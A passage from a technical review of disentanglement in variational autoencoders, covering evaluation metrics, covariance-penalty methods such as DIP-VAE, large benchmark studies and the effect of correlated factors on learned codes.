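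- **More latents than factors.** When each factor appeared as a sine and a cosine, DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, but MCC was about 0.85 and fell further as the number of latents per factor grew. For a code that mixed the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten.
- **Random codes.** MCC gave 0.83 to pure noise when there were half as many latents as samples. The largest chance correlation grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ latents and $n$ samples.

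Typical VAE experiments avoid some of these problems. With ten latents and five factors, they have two latents per factor, a ratio at which every score still separated mixed codes from unmixed ones. With ten latents, the chance correlation is about 0.02 for 10,000 images, but it rises to about 0.21 for 100 labelled images, which is no longer negligible. Joshi and colleagues did not cover noisy encoders or categorical factors, so their results don't carry over directly to sampled codes or to the shape factor in dSprites.

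### Looking for directions instead of dimensions

All of the table-based scores above assume that a factor should line up with a single latent dimension. As the rotation argument showed, a model may separate the factors along tilted directions instead. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, find these directions before they compute a score:

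1. Fix one factor, let the others vary, and encode a batch of images.
2. Run principal components analysis on the codes and keep the direction with the least variance. This is the direction that changes least while the factor stays the same.
3. Repeat for many values of the factor and combine the results into a single direction.
4. Do this for every factor, project the codes onto the resulting directions, and compute MIG on the projections. A similar procedure gives a new version of the FactorVAE score.

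For the 45-degree mixture, fixing $s_1$ leaves the codes spread along one diagonal. The direction of least variance is then the other diagonal, and projecting onto it recovers $s_1$. The mixture therefore gets a perfect score, although its DCI disentanglement is 0.

Saha and colleagues trained seven kinds of model with ten seeds each. These are the mean values of MIG before and after the search for directions:

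| Model | dSprites, MIG | dSprites, new MIG | Shapes3D, MIG | Shapes3D, new MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| AVAE | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

AVAE is a variant that matches the aggregate posterior closely to the prior and uses a deterministic encoder, so it has no diagonal noise to favour the latent axes. On Shapes3D, searching over latent directions moved its score from one of the lowest to the highest. The search also gave DIP-VAE-I a much higher score on Shapes3D, which suggests that the model had separated some of the factors along directions other than the axes. On dSprites, the search made almost no difference to either DIP-VAE variant.

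The new scores measure something different from the old ones. They use the same labels to find the directions and to compute the score, so they measure how separable the factors are for someone who already has labels. A person who changes one latent dimension at a time would still see several factors change together.

### Scores without true factors

Real datasets usually have no true factors to compare the latents with. For such data, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* proposes tools that replace the latent-by-factor table with a latent-by-feature table. The features are the columns of the input, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine, or the pixels of an image.

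One tool, FVH-LT, moves one latent dimension at a time across a range for each input, decodes every step, and records the variance of each output feature. Averaging these variances over inputs gives a table with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each output feature. For small movements, the entries are proportional to the squared entries of the decoder's Jacobian. The other tool, DBSR-LS, fits a sparse linear regression from the input features to the encoder means and separates the effects that belong to one latent from those that several share. The order of the latent dimensions changes each time a model is trained, so a matching step aligns the tables from repeated runs (ten for most datasets) before averaging them.

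The latent space separation index (LSSI) condenses such a table $A$ into a number between 0 and 1. Its main part measures how little the rows overlap,

$$\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \big|\,|A_{ki}|-|A_{ji}|\,\big|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \big(|A_{ki}|+|A_{ji}|\big)},$$

and two further factors lower it if the latents leave many features uncovered or if one latent does most of the work. An LSSI of 1 requires each informative latent to affect its own separate set of features.

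The paper reports that LSSI consistently rises and falls with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores on simulated data with known factors. Its results for the smaller simulated dataset, with 15 features and four factors, don't support this. These results use a version of LSSI that counts only the latents matched to true factors.

| Model | LSSI from traversals | LSSI from regression | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
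|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE (the paper's own model) | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.811 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.780 | 0.578 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| VAE | 0.703 | 0.851 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.661 | 0.995 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| β-VAE | 0.405 | 0.972 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Across the six models, LSSI from traversals has a rank correlation of only about 0.46 with the FactorVAE score, compared with about 0.89 with the β-VAE score. For example, DIP-VAE-II has the third-highest LSSI from traversals but the lowest FactorVAE score, and β-VAE has the reverse ranks. On the larger simulated dataset, four of the six models have a perfect 1.00 on both supervised scores, so these scores do little to distinguish the models.

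LSSI also relies on different factors affecting different features, which is plausible for some tables of measurements but not for images. Averaged over many images, moving a dSprites shape sideways changes largely the same pixels as moving it upwards. A code with one dimension for horizontal position and one for vertical would therefore have two overlapping rows and a low LSSI, even though the other metrics are designed to reward such a code. The highest LSSI in the paper's experiments was 0.12 on CelebA and 0.18 on MNIST, compared with 0.94 on the larger simulated dataset. FVH-LT may still be useful, since a map of which pixels a latent changes can help a person work out what the latent does.

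### What the scores leave out

None of these scores measures whether a person understands a latent dimension. The slider for the scrambled position code described earlier is little help in placing the heart, yet the code can get full marks. If every other factor has its own dimension, it gets the maximum DCI scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness when the probe is flexible enough, and the maximum MIG when the bins are fine enough. Its explicitness would be lower, because a simple probe can't unscramble the columns. But explicitness measures how much capacity a regression model needs, and what is easy for a deep tree may be impossible for a person.

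The scores can also be too low. In the earlier code, the position dimensions run along the diagonals of the image and are easy to name, but the code scores 0 on DCI disentanglement for position because each diagonal depends equally on the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

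## Benchmark experiments on images with known factors

Kumar and colleagues proposed the covariance penalty and reported the first evidence that it raises disentanglement scores. They compared a plain VAE, β-VAEs and both versions of DIP-VAE on dSprites, CelebA and a set of computer-drawn chairs. They used the network architectures and code sizes from the original β-VAE paper, varied β from 1 to 256, and measured scores and reconstruction error on test images.

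### The original results on dSprites

The main results for dSprites are below. Z-diff is the paper's name for the β-VAE score, and the reconstruction error is an average per pixel.

| Model | Z-diff (%) | SAP | Reconstruction error | Error relative to the VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 | 1.0 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 | 1.9 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 | 6.6 |
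| DIP-VAE-I, $\lambda_{od}$ = 10 | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 | 1.1 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 5 | 95.3 | 0.22 | 0.0023 | 1.4 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 500 | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 | 4.6 |

A light penalty worked well. Version I raised SAP from 0.04 to 0.19 and increased reconstruction error by only about 6%. Version II with a weight of 5 had a slightly higher SAP, but its error was about 35% higher. Both beat the β-VAE with β = 4, which had a SAP of 0.08 and almost twice the plain VAE's error.

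The paper concludes that its new objective, unlike that of β-VAE, "does not have any conflict between the data log-likelihood and the disentanglement". The table contradicts this, because no model in it combines a high SAP with a low error. The two DIP-VAEs with errors near the plain VAE's had a SAP of about 0.2, and the one that reached 0.53 had 4.6 times the plain VAE's error. The figures do support a weaker claim, that the covariance penalty increases error less than β-VAE does for a similar SAP. At a SAP of just over 0.5, version II's error was 30% lower than β-VAE's.

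The loophole in version II may explain part of the increase in reconstruction error, since an encoder that shrinks its means and adds noise gives the decoder less information. The paper doesn't report the encoder variances, so this is a guess.

Version II's lead over version I on dSprites may also come partly from the third-moment term, which only version II had there. The paper also introduced the SAP score itself. Kumar's group preferred SAP to Z-diff because it agreed better with their impression of the latent traversals, so the match between SAP scores and the traversals isn't independent evidence.

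### The original results on faces

The CelebA results look better for the "no conflict" claim, but the scores need a second look.

| Model | Z-diff (%) | SAP as printed | Reconstruction error | Error relative to the VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 7.5 | 0.35 | 0.0876 | 1.00 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 8.1 | 0.48 | 0.0937 | 1.07 |
| β-VAE, β = 32 | 6.4 | 3.72 | 0.1572 | 1.79 |
| DIP-VAE-I, $\lambda_{od}$ = 2 | 14.8 | 3.69 | 0.0904 | 1.03 |
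| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 1 | 7.1 | 2.94 | 0.0884 | 1.01 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}$ = 80 | 11.5 | 3.93 | 0.1477 | 1.69 |

SAP is the difference between two numbers that lie between 0 and 1, so the CelebA column, which lists an SAP of 3.93, must be in percent, although the paper doesn't label it that way. The best SAP on faces is then 0.039, slightly below the plain VAE's score on dSprites. For a typical attribute, such as blond hair, this means the most predictive latent dimension was only about four percentage points more accurate than the second most predictive. The best Z-diff, 14.8%, is also low, though well above the 2.5% expected from guessing if the classifier had to choose among all 40 attributes.

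On face images, DIP-VAE-I raised the SAP score about tenfold with 3% more reconstruction error, which is close to the promised result. But the score started near zero, and even after the increase there was no clear match between attributes and single latent dimensions.

They also tested how well the code predicts the attributes. For each attribute, they took the average code of the training images that have it, subtracted the average code of those that don't, and classified test images by their position along the resulting direction. The paper lists the 12 attributes whose accuracy changed most between methods. DIP-VAE-I beat the plain VAE on ten of them, by at most three points (blond hair, from 88.9% to 91.9%), and was two points worse on "no beard". Increasing β lowered β-VAE's accuracy. The direction usually combines many dimensions, so this test shows that the penalty preserved information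 about the attributes but gives little evidence of what any one dimension means.

Scores on the chairs dataset were not useful, because only two of its factors have labels and the scores for those were already close to the maximum. The researchers judged the traversals by eye instead.

### Fourteen thousand models

Both tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much it would change if the same model were retrained. Locatello and colleagues measured this variation by training every combination of six methods (β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, the two DIP-VAEs, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information the code may carry), eight datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. Reproducing the resulting 14,400 models would take about 2.9 years on a single GPU. All the models used the same convolutional architecture and optimiser, and had ten latent dimensions.

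The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D, Cars3D (rendered cars), SmallNORB (grey-scale photographs of toys) and three harder variants of dSprites. One variant colours the shapes at random, another puts them on a noisy background, and the third puts them on patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. In the sample reconstructions for the third variant, the shape was missing entirely.

The six methods' score ranges overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best across datasets and scores. DIP-VAE-I was consistently lower on the interventional score IRS but comparable to the rest on the other scores. A run with a good seed and a badly chosen penalty strength often beat a run with a bad seed and a well-chosen strength.

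A regression that predicts a model's score from its method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

The averages in the text don't quite match the paper's own breakdown by dataset and score. Averaging every entry there gives 43% and 64%. The published figures come out exactly if one leaves out MPI3D and IRS, so they probably predate the addition of those two. The breakdown also shows how much the shares vary:

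| Dataset and score | Explained by method | By method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB, MIG | 72% | 89% | 11% |
| dSprites, MIG | 27% | 71% | 29% |
| Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement | 21% | 79% | 21% |
| Shapes3D, MIG | 21% | 57% | 43% |
| Cars3D, SAP | 8% | 13% | 87% |

The larger study tested DIP-VAE under different conditions from the 2017 work, so its results should not be read as a failed replication. It used smaller batches, no third-moment term, and penalty strengths only up to 50, whereas the version II model that reached a SAP of 0.53 on dSprites had a weight of 500. Locatello and colleagues fixed the strengths in advance to avoid tuning any method on the results, and they acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values. The study does show that, with moderate penalties and under equal conditions, the choice between a covariance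 penalty and a rival method matters less than the strength of the penalty and chance variation between runs.

### Choosing a good model without labels

If luck matters this much, a practitioner would want to train many models and keep the good ones. But the scores that identify good models all require the true factors, and someone who knows those factors has little need for an unsupervised method. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose models without labels.

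They first tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the sampled codes, all of which can be computed without labels. Some of these correlated with some disentanglement scores on some datasets, but they found no usable pattern.

The next experiment used settings borrowed from another dataset, whereas the earlier figures, 81.9% and 62.1%, were for settings reused on the same dataset. Each entry in the table is the share of trials in which the borrowed setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model, which would be about 50% by chance.

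| | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Another score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Settings carry over well only when both the dataset and the score stay the same, and in that case one already has the labels. Someone who tunes DIP-VAE on dSprites by MIG, then trains it on medical scans and hopes for a code that does well on another measure, has changed both. The only reliable transfer between datasets was from dSprites to its coloured variant. Even with a good setting, one still doesn't know which of its 50 seeds to trust.

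### Whether higher scores make learning easier

One expected benefit of disentanglement was that later tasks would need fewer labelled examples. The 2020 study tested this on a simple task, predicting the true factors from the encoder means. It used either logistic regression or boosted decision trees, trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images. It measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 images divided by the accuracy with 10,000.

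Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency, except for boosted trees with the MIG and DCI disentanglement scores on Shapes3D and, to some extent, Cars3D. Some AnnealedVAE models looked very efficient on the *Scream* images, but only because they were so inaccurate with 10,000 images that they did nearly as well with 100.

Most scores correlated with plain accuracy on the dSprites variants and, to a lesser degree, on Shapes3D. This might mean that separated factors are easier to predict, or equally that the scores partly measure how much information the code contains, which would raise accuracy however the code is arranged. Lower total correlation in the sampled codes didn't consistently improve accuracy either. This counts against the covariance penalty in particular, because its purpose is to lower dependence across the dataset. But the researchers warn that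 none of their methods disentangled reliably, so the experiment had few properly disentangled models that could have shown a benefit.

### A smaller comparison from 2025

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* reports newer figures for version II. The experiments covered six kinds of model on five datasets, with three seeds each. Results for four of the models are below. The MPI3D results use MIG instead of DCI disentanglement because the DCI calculation failed for several runs on that dataset.

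| Dataset (score) | VAE | β-TCVAE, all weights 1 | β-VAE, β = 4 | DIP-VAE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (DCI) | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.305 | 0.171 |
| Shapes3D (DCI) | 0.669 | 0.681 | 0.805 | 0.867 |
| MPI3D (MIG) | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.105 |
| CelebA (DCI) | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| SmallNORB (DCI) | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.223 | 0.227 |

VAEs with a covariance penalty did better than the plain VAE on three datasets and worse on two. These differences are uncertain. On dSprites, the standard deviation across seeds for DIP-VAE-II was 0.102, larger than its lead of 0.071. The Shapes3D result uses only two seeds because the DCI calculation returned minus infinity for the third.

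The study set the weights on all three parts of the β-TCVAE's KL term to 1, which gives the ordinary VAE objective. Any gap between its scores and the plain VAE's therefore reflects chance or small differences in implementation. On CelebA this gap is 0.018, more than half the gap between the plain VAE and DIP-VAE-II. The study nonetheless names the β-TCVAE as the best model on SmallNORB. It also names FactorVAE as the best on MPI3D with a MIG of 0.079, although the study's detailed results put DIP-VAE-II, the plain VAE and the β-TCVAE all above that.

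The study deliberately didn't tune any method. It used penalty weights of 10 and 100, and although it prints the same symbol for both, the first is presumably the off-diagonal weight. Kumar's group used the same ten-to-one ratio for version I on dSprites, but equal weights for version II.

The study's measure of causal effect strength is more informative than the ranking. It is how much the decoded image changes when one latent dimension is moved and the rest are held fixed. On dSprites, DIP-VAE-II spread this effect more evenly over its ten dimensions than any other model did, with a coefficient of variation of 0.17, compared with 0.51 for β-VAE. All ten dimensions changed the image noticeably. But dSprites has only five factors, so the ten dimensions can't each represent a different one. Either several dimensions share a factor or some dimensions mix factors, and the very low MIG (0.022)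 is consistent with both. The plain VAE also used all ten dimensions on this dataset, so the penalty didn't create the surplus dimensions, but it didn't remove them either.

The study's MIG results are also mixed. Version II scored higher than the plain VAE on dSprites (0.022 against 0.005), Shapes3D (0.089 against 0.035) and MPI3D, but the two were nearly equal on CelebA (0.003 against 0.004) and SmallNORB (0.099 against 0.097). Version II's advantage looks clearest on Shapes3D, the only dataset where its lead exceeded its standard deviation across seeds on both DCI disentanglement and MIG.

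### Whether the penalty decorrelates the code

A covariance penalty should at least remove covariance, whether or not it improves the scores. Locatello and colleagues checked this for all their models by fitting a Gaussian and computing its total correlation, once for sampled codes and once for encoder means.

In the sampled codes, the methods mostly worked as intended. Plain VAEs had the highest total correlation on every dataset except SmallNORB. Total correlation fell steadily as β rose in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and it was low for both DIP-VAEs almost everywhere.

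The encoder means behaved quite differently. A stronger penalty substantially raised their total correlation in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and raised it less in FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I kept it low throughout. DIP-VAE-II kept it low on some datasets, including Shapes3D, but not on dSprites or MPI3D. The difference matters because nearly everyone uses the means as the code, and nearly all the scores are computed from them.

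DIP-VAE-I's success here is nearly automatic because the measurement uses the same covariance matrix that the training term penalises. The researchers also estimated mutual information, a more telling measurement that picks up nonlinear relations. As the penalty grew, the average mutual information between dimensions generally fell in the sampled codes of the other methods, but with DIP-VAE-I it rose in both the sampled codes and the means. The paper describes this measurement inconsistently. The main text and captions refer to mutual information between dimensions of the code, while the appendix refers to mutual information between codes and factors. If the main text is right, DIP-VAE-I made the codes less correlated but more dependent.

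Locatello and colleagues attribute the rise to the requirement that every encoder mean have a variance of 1. This fits the earlier argument about splitting, in which the spare dimensions encode further functions of the same factors that are uncorrelated but not independent.

### Where the correlated means come from

A stronger β can make the means more correlated because it strengthens the KL penalty, which makes more dimensions passive. A passive dimension's mean barely varies, but it can still correlate with the other means, as in the earlier example of dimensions A and B. In a sampled code, noise hides this correlation.

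Bonheme and Grzes reported this pattern in *Be More Active!*, and Clapham and colleagues reproduced it in 2026 with β-VAEs and identifiable VAEs (models whose encoder and prior also receive a label, such as the object's category). The average absolute correlation between encoder means was 0.03 to 0.04 among active dimensions. It was 0.17 to 0.23 among passive dimensions and between passive and active ones. Since the passive dimensions were about equally correlated with all the others, the researchers suspect that they all carry a weak copy of one shared source, rather than being linked pair by pair.

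This can distort the total correlation so much that almost all the measured dependence comes from dimensions the decoder ignores. As a rough example, take a ten-dimensional code with five active and five passive dimensions. Total correlation is about half the sum of the squared correlations between pairs of dimensions. The 10 pairs of active dimensions have correlations of about 0.035 and contribute around 0.006 nats. The other 35 pairs include a passive dimension, have correlations of about 0.2, and contribute over half a nat. In the sampled codes, the correlations in these 35 pairs nearly vanish. The encoder means of the deeply passive dimensions had a standard deviation of about 0.006, so adding unit noise reduces a correlation of 0.2 with an active dimension to roughly 0.001.

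The two DIP-VAEs differ as this would predict. Version I penalises passive dimensions, so few remain to produce correlated means. Version II allows them, and their covariances are too small for its off-diagonal term to have much effect. But Clapham and colleagues didn't test either DIP-VAE, so this explanation of version II's failures on dSprites and MPI3D is an inference from other models.

Correlated passive dimensions do little harm when someone reads a code through latent traversals, because changing a passive dimension doesn't change the image, but they matter more when a classifier uses the code. The same researchers trained a β-VAE with 128 latent dimensions on dSprites, and 118 of them became passive. They then rescaled every dimension to the same variance and trained a linear classifier to predict the factors. Adding the passive dimensions to the active ones improved its accuracy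 by 7 points for size, 8 for rotation and 18 to 22 for position. When they used sampled codes instead of the means, the passive dimensions predicted the factors no better than chance.

The boosted trees behind the 2020 study's DCI scores ignore a dimension's scale, as MIG's bins do, so a passive dimension's faint trace of a factor can count as much as a strong signal. Clapham and colleagues write that disentanglement research missed this content because it conventionally evaluates sampled codes. They cite the 2020 study for this claim, but that study scored the means. Its scores may therefore already partly reflect these faint traces, particularly for methods that leave many dimensions passive.

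### Correlated encoder variances

Even a code with perfectly decorrelated means can have another kind of dependence, because the encoder variances can rise and fall together.

In *An Emergent Variance Scale in Learned Representations of QCD Jets*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied VAEs trained on simulated particle jets, the sprays of particles that a fast quark or gluon produces in a collider. In one of their models, all 32 latent dimensions were active and their means had an average absolute correlation of 0.05, while the logarithms of the encoder variances had an average correlation of 0.93. The encoder in effect set one overall level of precision for each jet across all 32 dimensions.

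They then ran the same analysis on ordinary image datasets. These figures are for VAEs with 32 dimensions, counting only the active ones:

| Dataset | KL weight β | Average absolute correlation of means | Average correlation of log-variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets (particle lists) | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
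| dSprites | 1 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

Neither version of the covariance penalty can detect correlation between the encoder variances of different dimensions. By the law of total covariance, these variances enter the covariance matrix only on the diagonal, as averages over the dataset. Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 0.1 for half of the images and 0.5 for the other half. The variances are perfectly correlated if the same images have the larger variance in both dimensions, and independent if the halves are unrelated. The average is 0.3 either way, so the penalty is the same. The optional third-moment term doesn't help when the variances are unrelated to the means, because the dependence first appears in fourth moments, such as the average of $z_i^2 z_j^2$. Li and colleagues trained with the KL term and no covariance penalty, so this conclusion comes from the formula and nobody has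 yet tested it on a trained DIP-VAE.

The dependence this creates between sampled codes can be weak. In the example above, if the total variances are 1, the correlation between $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ is about 0.02. The bigger loss for interpretability is that people normally discard the variances when they read the code. In the jet models, the variances contained physical information that someone would have missed even after interpreting all 32 means. The log-variance of one dimension had a correlation of −0.74 with the number of particles in the jet. When Li and colleagues changed eight parameters of the simulation one at a time, the variances responded most strongly to the strength of the nuclear force that governs how jets radiate.

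This kind of dependence hardly showed up on dSprites, the dataset researchers most often use to test disentanglement. Correlations were between −0.02 and 0.17 at every setting tested.

### What these datasets leave untested

Locatello and colleagues list the limits of their study, most of which also apply to the other experiments. They tested only images, mostly synthetic ones, and only convolutional networks. They varied the weight of the penalty but not the size of the latent code, the batch size or the reconstruction loss. For a covariance penalty, the size of the latent code and the batch size probably matter most, because the first determines how many dimensions are spare and the second determines how noisy the covariance estimate is.

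They also drew training and test images from the same full set of combinations, without splitting it. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare training objectives and the data-generating process is known. But their scores don't show how a code represents a combination that was absent from training, such as a large heart in the top left corner. Someone who wants to rely on a named dimension needs to know that its meaning holds outside the training data.

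The benchmarks also come with a short, complete list of factors, which makes scoring and tuning possible. On chairs, two labelled factors were too few to separate the methods. On CelebA, researchers have to treat 40 labels as if they were the factors, though these omit lighting and camera angle, among others. A dimension that cleanly tracked the direction of the light would not raise the score.

The most important limitation is that most of these benchmarks satisfy the penalty's own assumption that the factors are uncorrelated. In dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, every combination of factor values occurs equally often, so the true factors have exactly zero covariance, which is the property the penalty pushes the code towards. In photographs of faces, beards, lipstick and sex are correlated. CelebA is the only dataset in the 2025 comparison with strongly correlated factors, and on it every penalised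 model scored below the plain VAE on DCI disentanglement. DIP-VAE-II scored lowest among the penalised models with continuous codes.

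## Experiments on data whose factors are correlated

Tall people tend to have long feet. Photographs of cows usually have grass in the background, and photographs of camels usually have sand. Such correlations can arise because one factor affects the other directly or because a third, such as age, affects both. The choice of which images to collect can also create them.

Kumar and colleagues raised this problem at the end of the paper that proposed the covariance penalty. They gave the link between sex and beards mentioned earlier as an example of natural bias, because it is a fact about people. If a collection contained many more smiling men than smiling women, sex and smiling would look dependent only because of how someone assembled the photographs, and they called this bias artificial. They left both cases to future work, adding that natural bias makes the goal less well defined.

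The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on covariances in the training images. In both, it raises the loss for a code that gives each factor its own latent dimension, even though the identifiability theorem of Simon and colleagues allows dependent factors.

### Two factors with a correlation of 0.6

Suppose $s_1$ is foot length and $s_2$ is height, both Gaussian and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If the encoder means were exactly $s_1$ and $s_2$, the sum of the squared off-diagonal covariances would be $2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$. With $\lambda_{od}=10$, that adds 7.2 to the loss.

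How close can a code get to the true factors with zero covariance? In *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) proved that exactly one linear code has the identity as its covariance matrix and keeps each new variable as correlated as possible, on average, with its original. For standardised variables, it multiplies them by $P^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of their correlation matrix $P$. Here that gives

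$$z_1 = 1.19\,s_1 - 0.40\,s_2, \qquad z_2 = 1.19\,s_2 - 0.40\,s_1.$$

The correlations between the new and old variables are the entries of

$$P^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix}0.95 & 0.32\\ 0.32 & 0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

Squaring the correlations gives each latent an $R^2$ of 0.90 with its own factor and 0.10 with the other. The same matrix converts codes back into factors, so $s_1 = 0.95\,z_1 + 0.32\,z_2$. Raising $z_1$ by one unit to lengthen the feet also makes the person 0.32 standard deviations taller.

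A second decorrelated code uses the principal axes, so its latents are the sum and the difference of the two factors, each rescaled to variance 1. The first latent is roughly body size, and the second is foot length relative to height. The table compares the three codes, ignoring encoder noise.

| | True factors | Closest decorrelated code | Principal axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-diagonal penalty at $\lambda_{od}=10$ | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
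| Change in ($s_1$, $s_2$) when $z_1$ rises by 1 | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.89, 0.89) |
| $R^2$ of $z_1$ with $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 1.00, 0.36 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| SAP on the correlated data | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| SAP on data with independent factors | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |

On the correlated data, the mixed code gets a higher SAP score than the true factors, because foot length partly predicts height, which narrows the gap between the best and second-best latent. The ranking reverses on test data in which the factors vary independently. A score on correlated data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images it comes from.

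An actual VAE may well learn the principal axes, because the diagonal encoder pushes the decoder's columns towards being perpendicular, as Rolínek and colleagues showed. If the two factors change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the columns are perpendicular for the principal axes but not for the closest decorrelated code.

### A likelihood that rewards mixing

Like the covariance penalty, an independent prior can push a model away from the true factors when they are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model with an independent prior can't match the distribution of images exactly if its code is disentangled and the true factors are dependent. A disentangled code only relabels each factor separately, so an independent prior over the latents gives an independent distribution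 over the factors. The model then generates some combinations, such as long feet on a short person, more often than they occur in the data. In the example above, this puts the model's average log-likelihood at least 0.22 nats per image below the best achievable, where 0.22 nats is the total correlation of the two factors.

Locatello and colleagues proved in their impossibility theorem that entangled and disentangled models can fit the data equally well. When the factors are correlated, the disentangled model fits strictly worse. Training a plain VAE therefore already favors mixing the factors, and the covariance penalty strengthens that tendency.

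### The controlled test that included DIP-VAE

Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair of factors at a time in the training images of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. They scaled both factors from 0 to 1 and made the probability of a combination fall with the gap between its two values, following a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. All other factors stayed uniform. For each dataset and each $\sigma$, they trained 180 models, one for each combination of six methods (including both versions of DIP-VAE), six penalty strengths and five seeds.

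Their main score measures how far two factors share latent dimensions. Boosted trees predict each factor from the code, and the importance of each latent for each factor gives the weight of the link between them. Links are then deleted from weakest to strongest, and the score is the weight at which the two factors no longer connect through a shared latent. A higher score means the two factors are more entangled.

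These results are for object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, averaged over all methods. The second column gives the correlation that each $\sigma$ would produce if both factors were continuous. The third gives the $R^2$ between a latent and the wrong factor in the closest decorrelated linear code, which is $\tfrac12(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})$ for a correlation $\rho$.

| $\sigma$ | Approximate correlation | $R^2$ with the wrong factor | Score, correlated pair | Median score, other pairs |
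|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets. For rotation and horizontal position in dSprites, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and for the two joint angles in MPI3D, it rose from 0.16 to 0.20. In these datasets, though, the other pairs already scored 0.13 to 0.16, so the models hadn't separated the factors well even without the correlation. The pattern also held for each of the six methods separately, including both DIP-VAEs.

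Of the 180 models trained on Shapes3D at $\sigma = 0.2$, the one with the highest DCI disentanglement score had two latents that mixed size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation and the other ran across it, as in the principal-axis code. The model could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had essentially zero probability in training, so it had kept the information about both factors but encoded it along the wrong axes.

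Most of the usual scores did not detect the entanglement. Computed over all factors, they showed no clear trend with correlation strength, partly because averaging hides a single entangled pair. Among scores restricted to the two correlated factors, only DCI disentanglement tracked the entanglement. A single overall score is therefore weak evidence that a method handles correlated data.

### Fixing the code with a few labels

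If the latents are a linear mixture of the factors and no information has been lost, a small amount of labelled data should be enough to separate the factors, and in the Shapes3D experiment it was. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two latents that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those latents to the factors, and replaced the latents with its predictions. With 100 labels, about 0.02% of the dataset, the score at $\sigma=0.2$ fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only a little further, to 0.15. At $\sigma=0.4$, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the scores for the other pairs.

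The correction is less reliable for a factor such as colour, which has no natural order, or when the mixture involves more than two latents. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The labelled images came from a set with independent factors, which a practitioner would have to assemble deliberately.

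The other remedy needs no labels, only pairs of images that differ in a single factor, as nearby video frames might. For example, two images of people with the same height but slightly different feet show which direction is foot length, even if almost everyone in the dataset has feet in proportion to their height. The researchers trained 360 models on such pairs, with the factors still correlated across the dataset. On Shapes3D, the models often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score however strong the correlation was.

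### Asking only that every combination be possible

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, kept the unsupervised setting but weakened the requirement on the latent code. They require only a factorized support, meaning that any value of one latent can occur with any value of another, however rarely. Independent latents always satisfy this, but correlated latents can too. For example, animal and background may be correlated because cows rarely appear on sand, but the combination is still possible.

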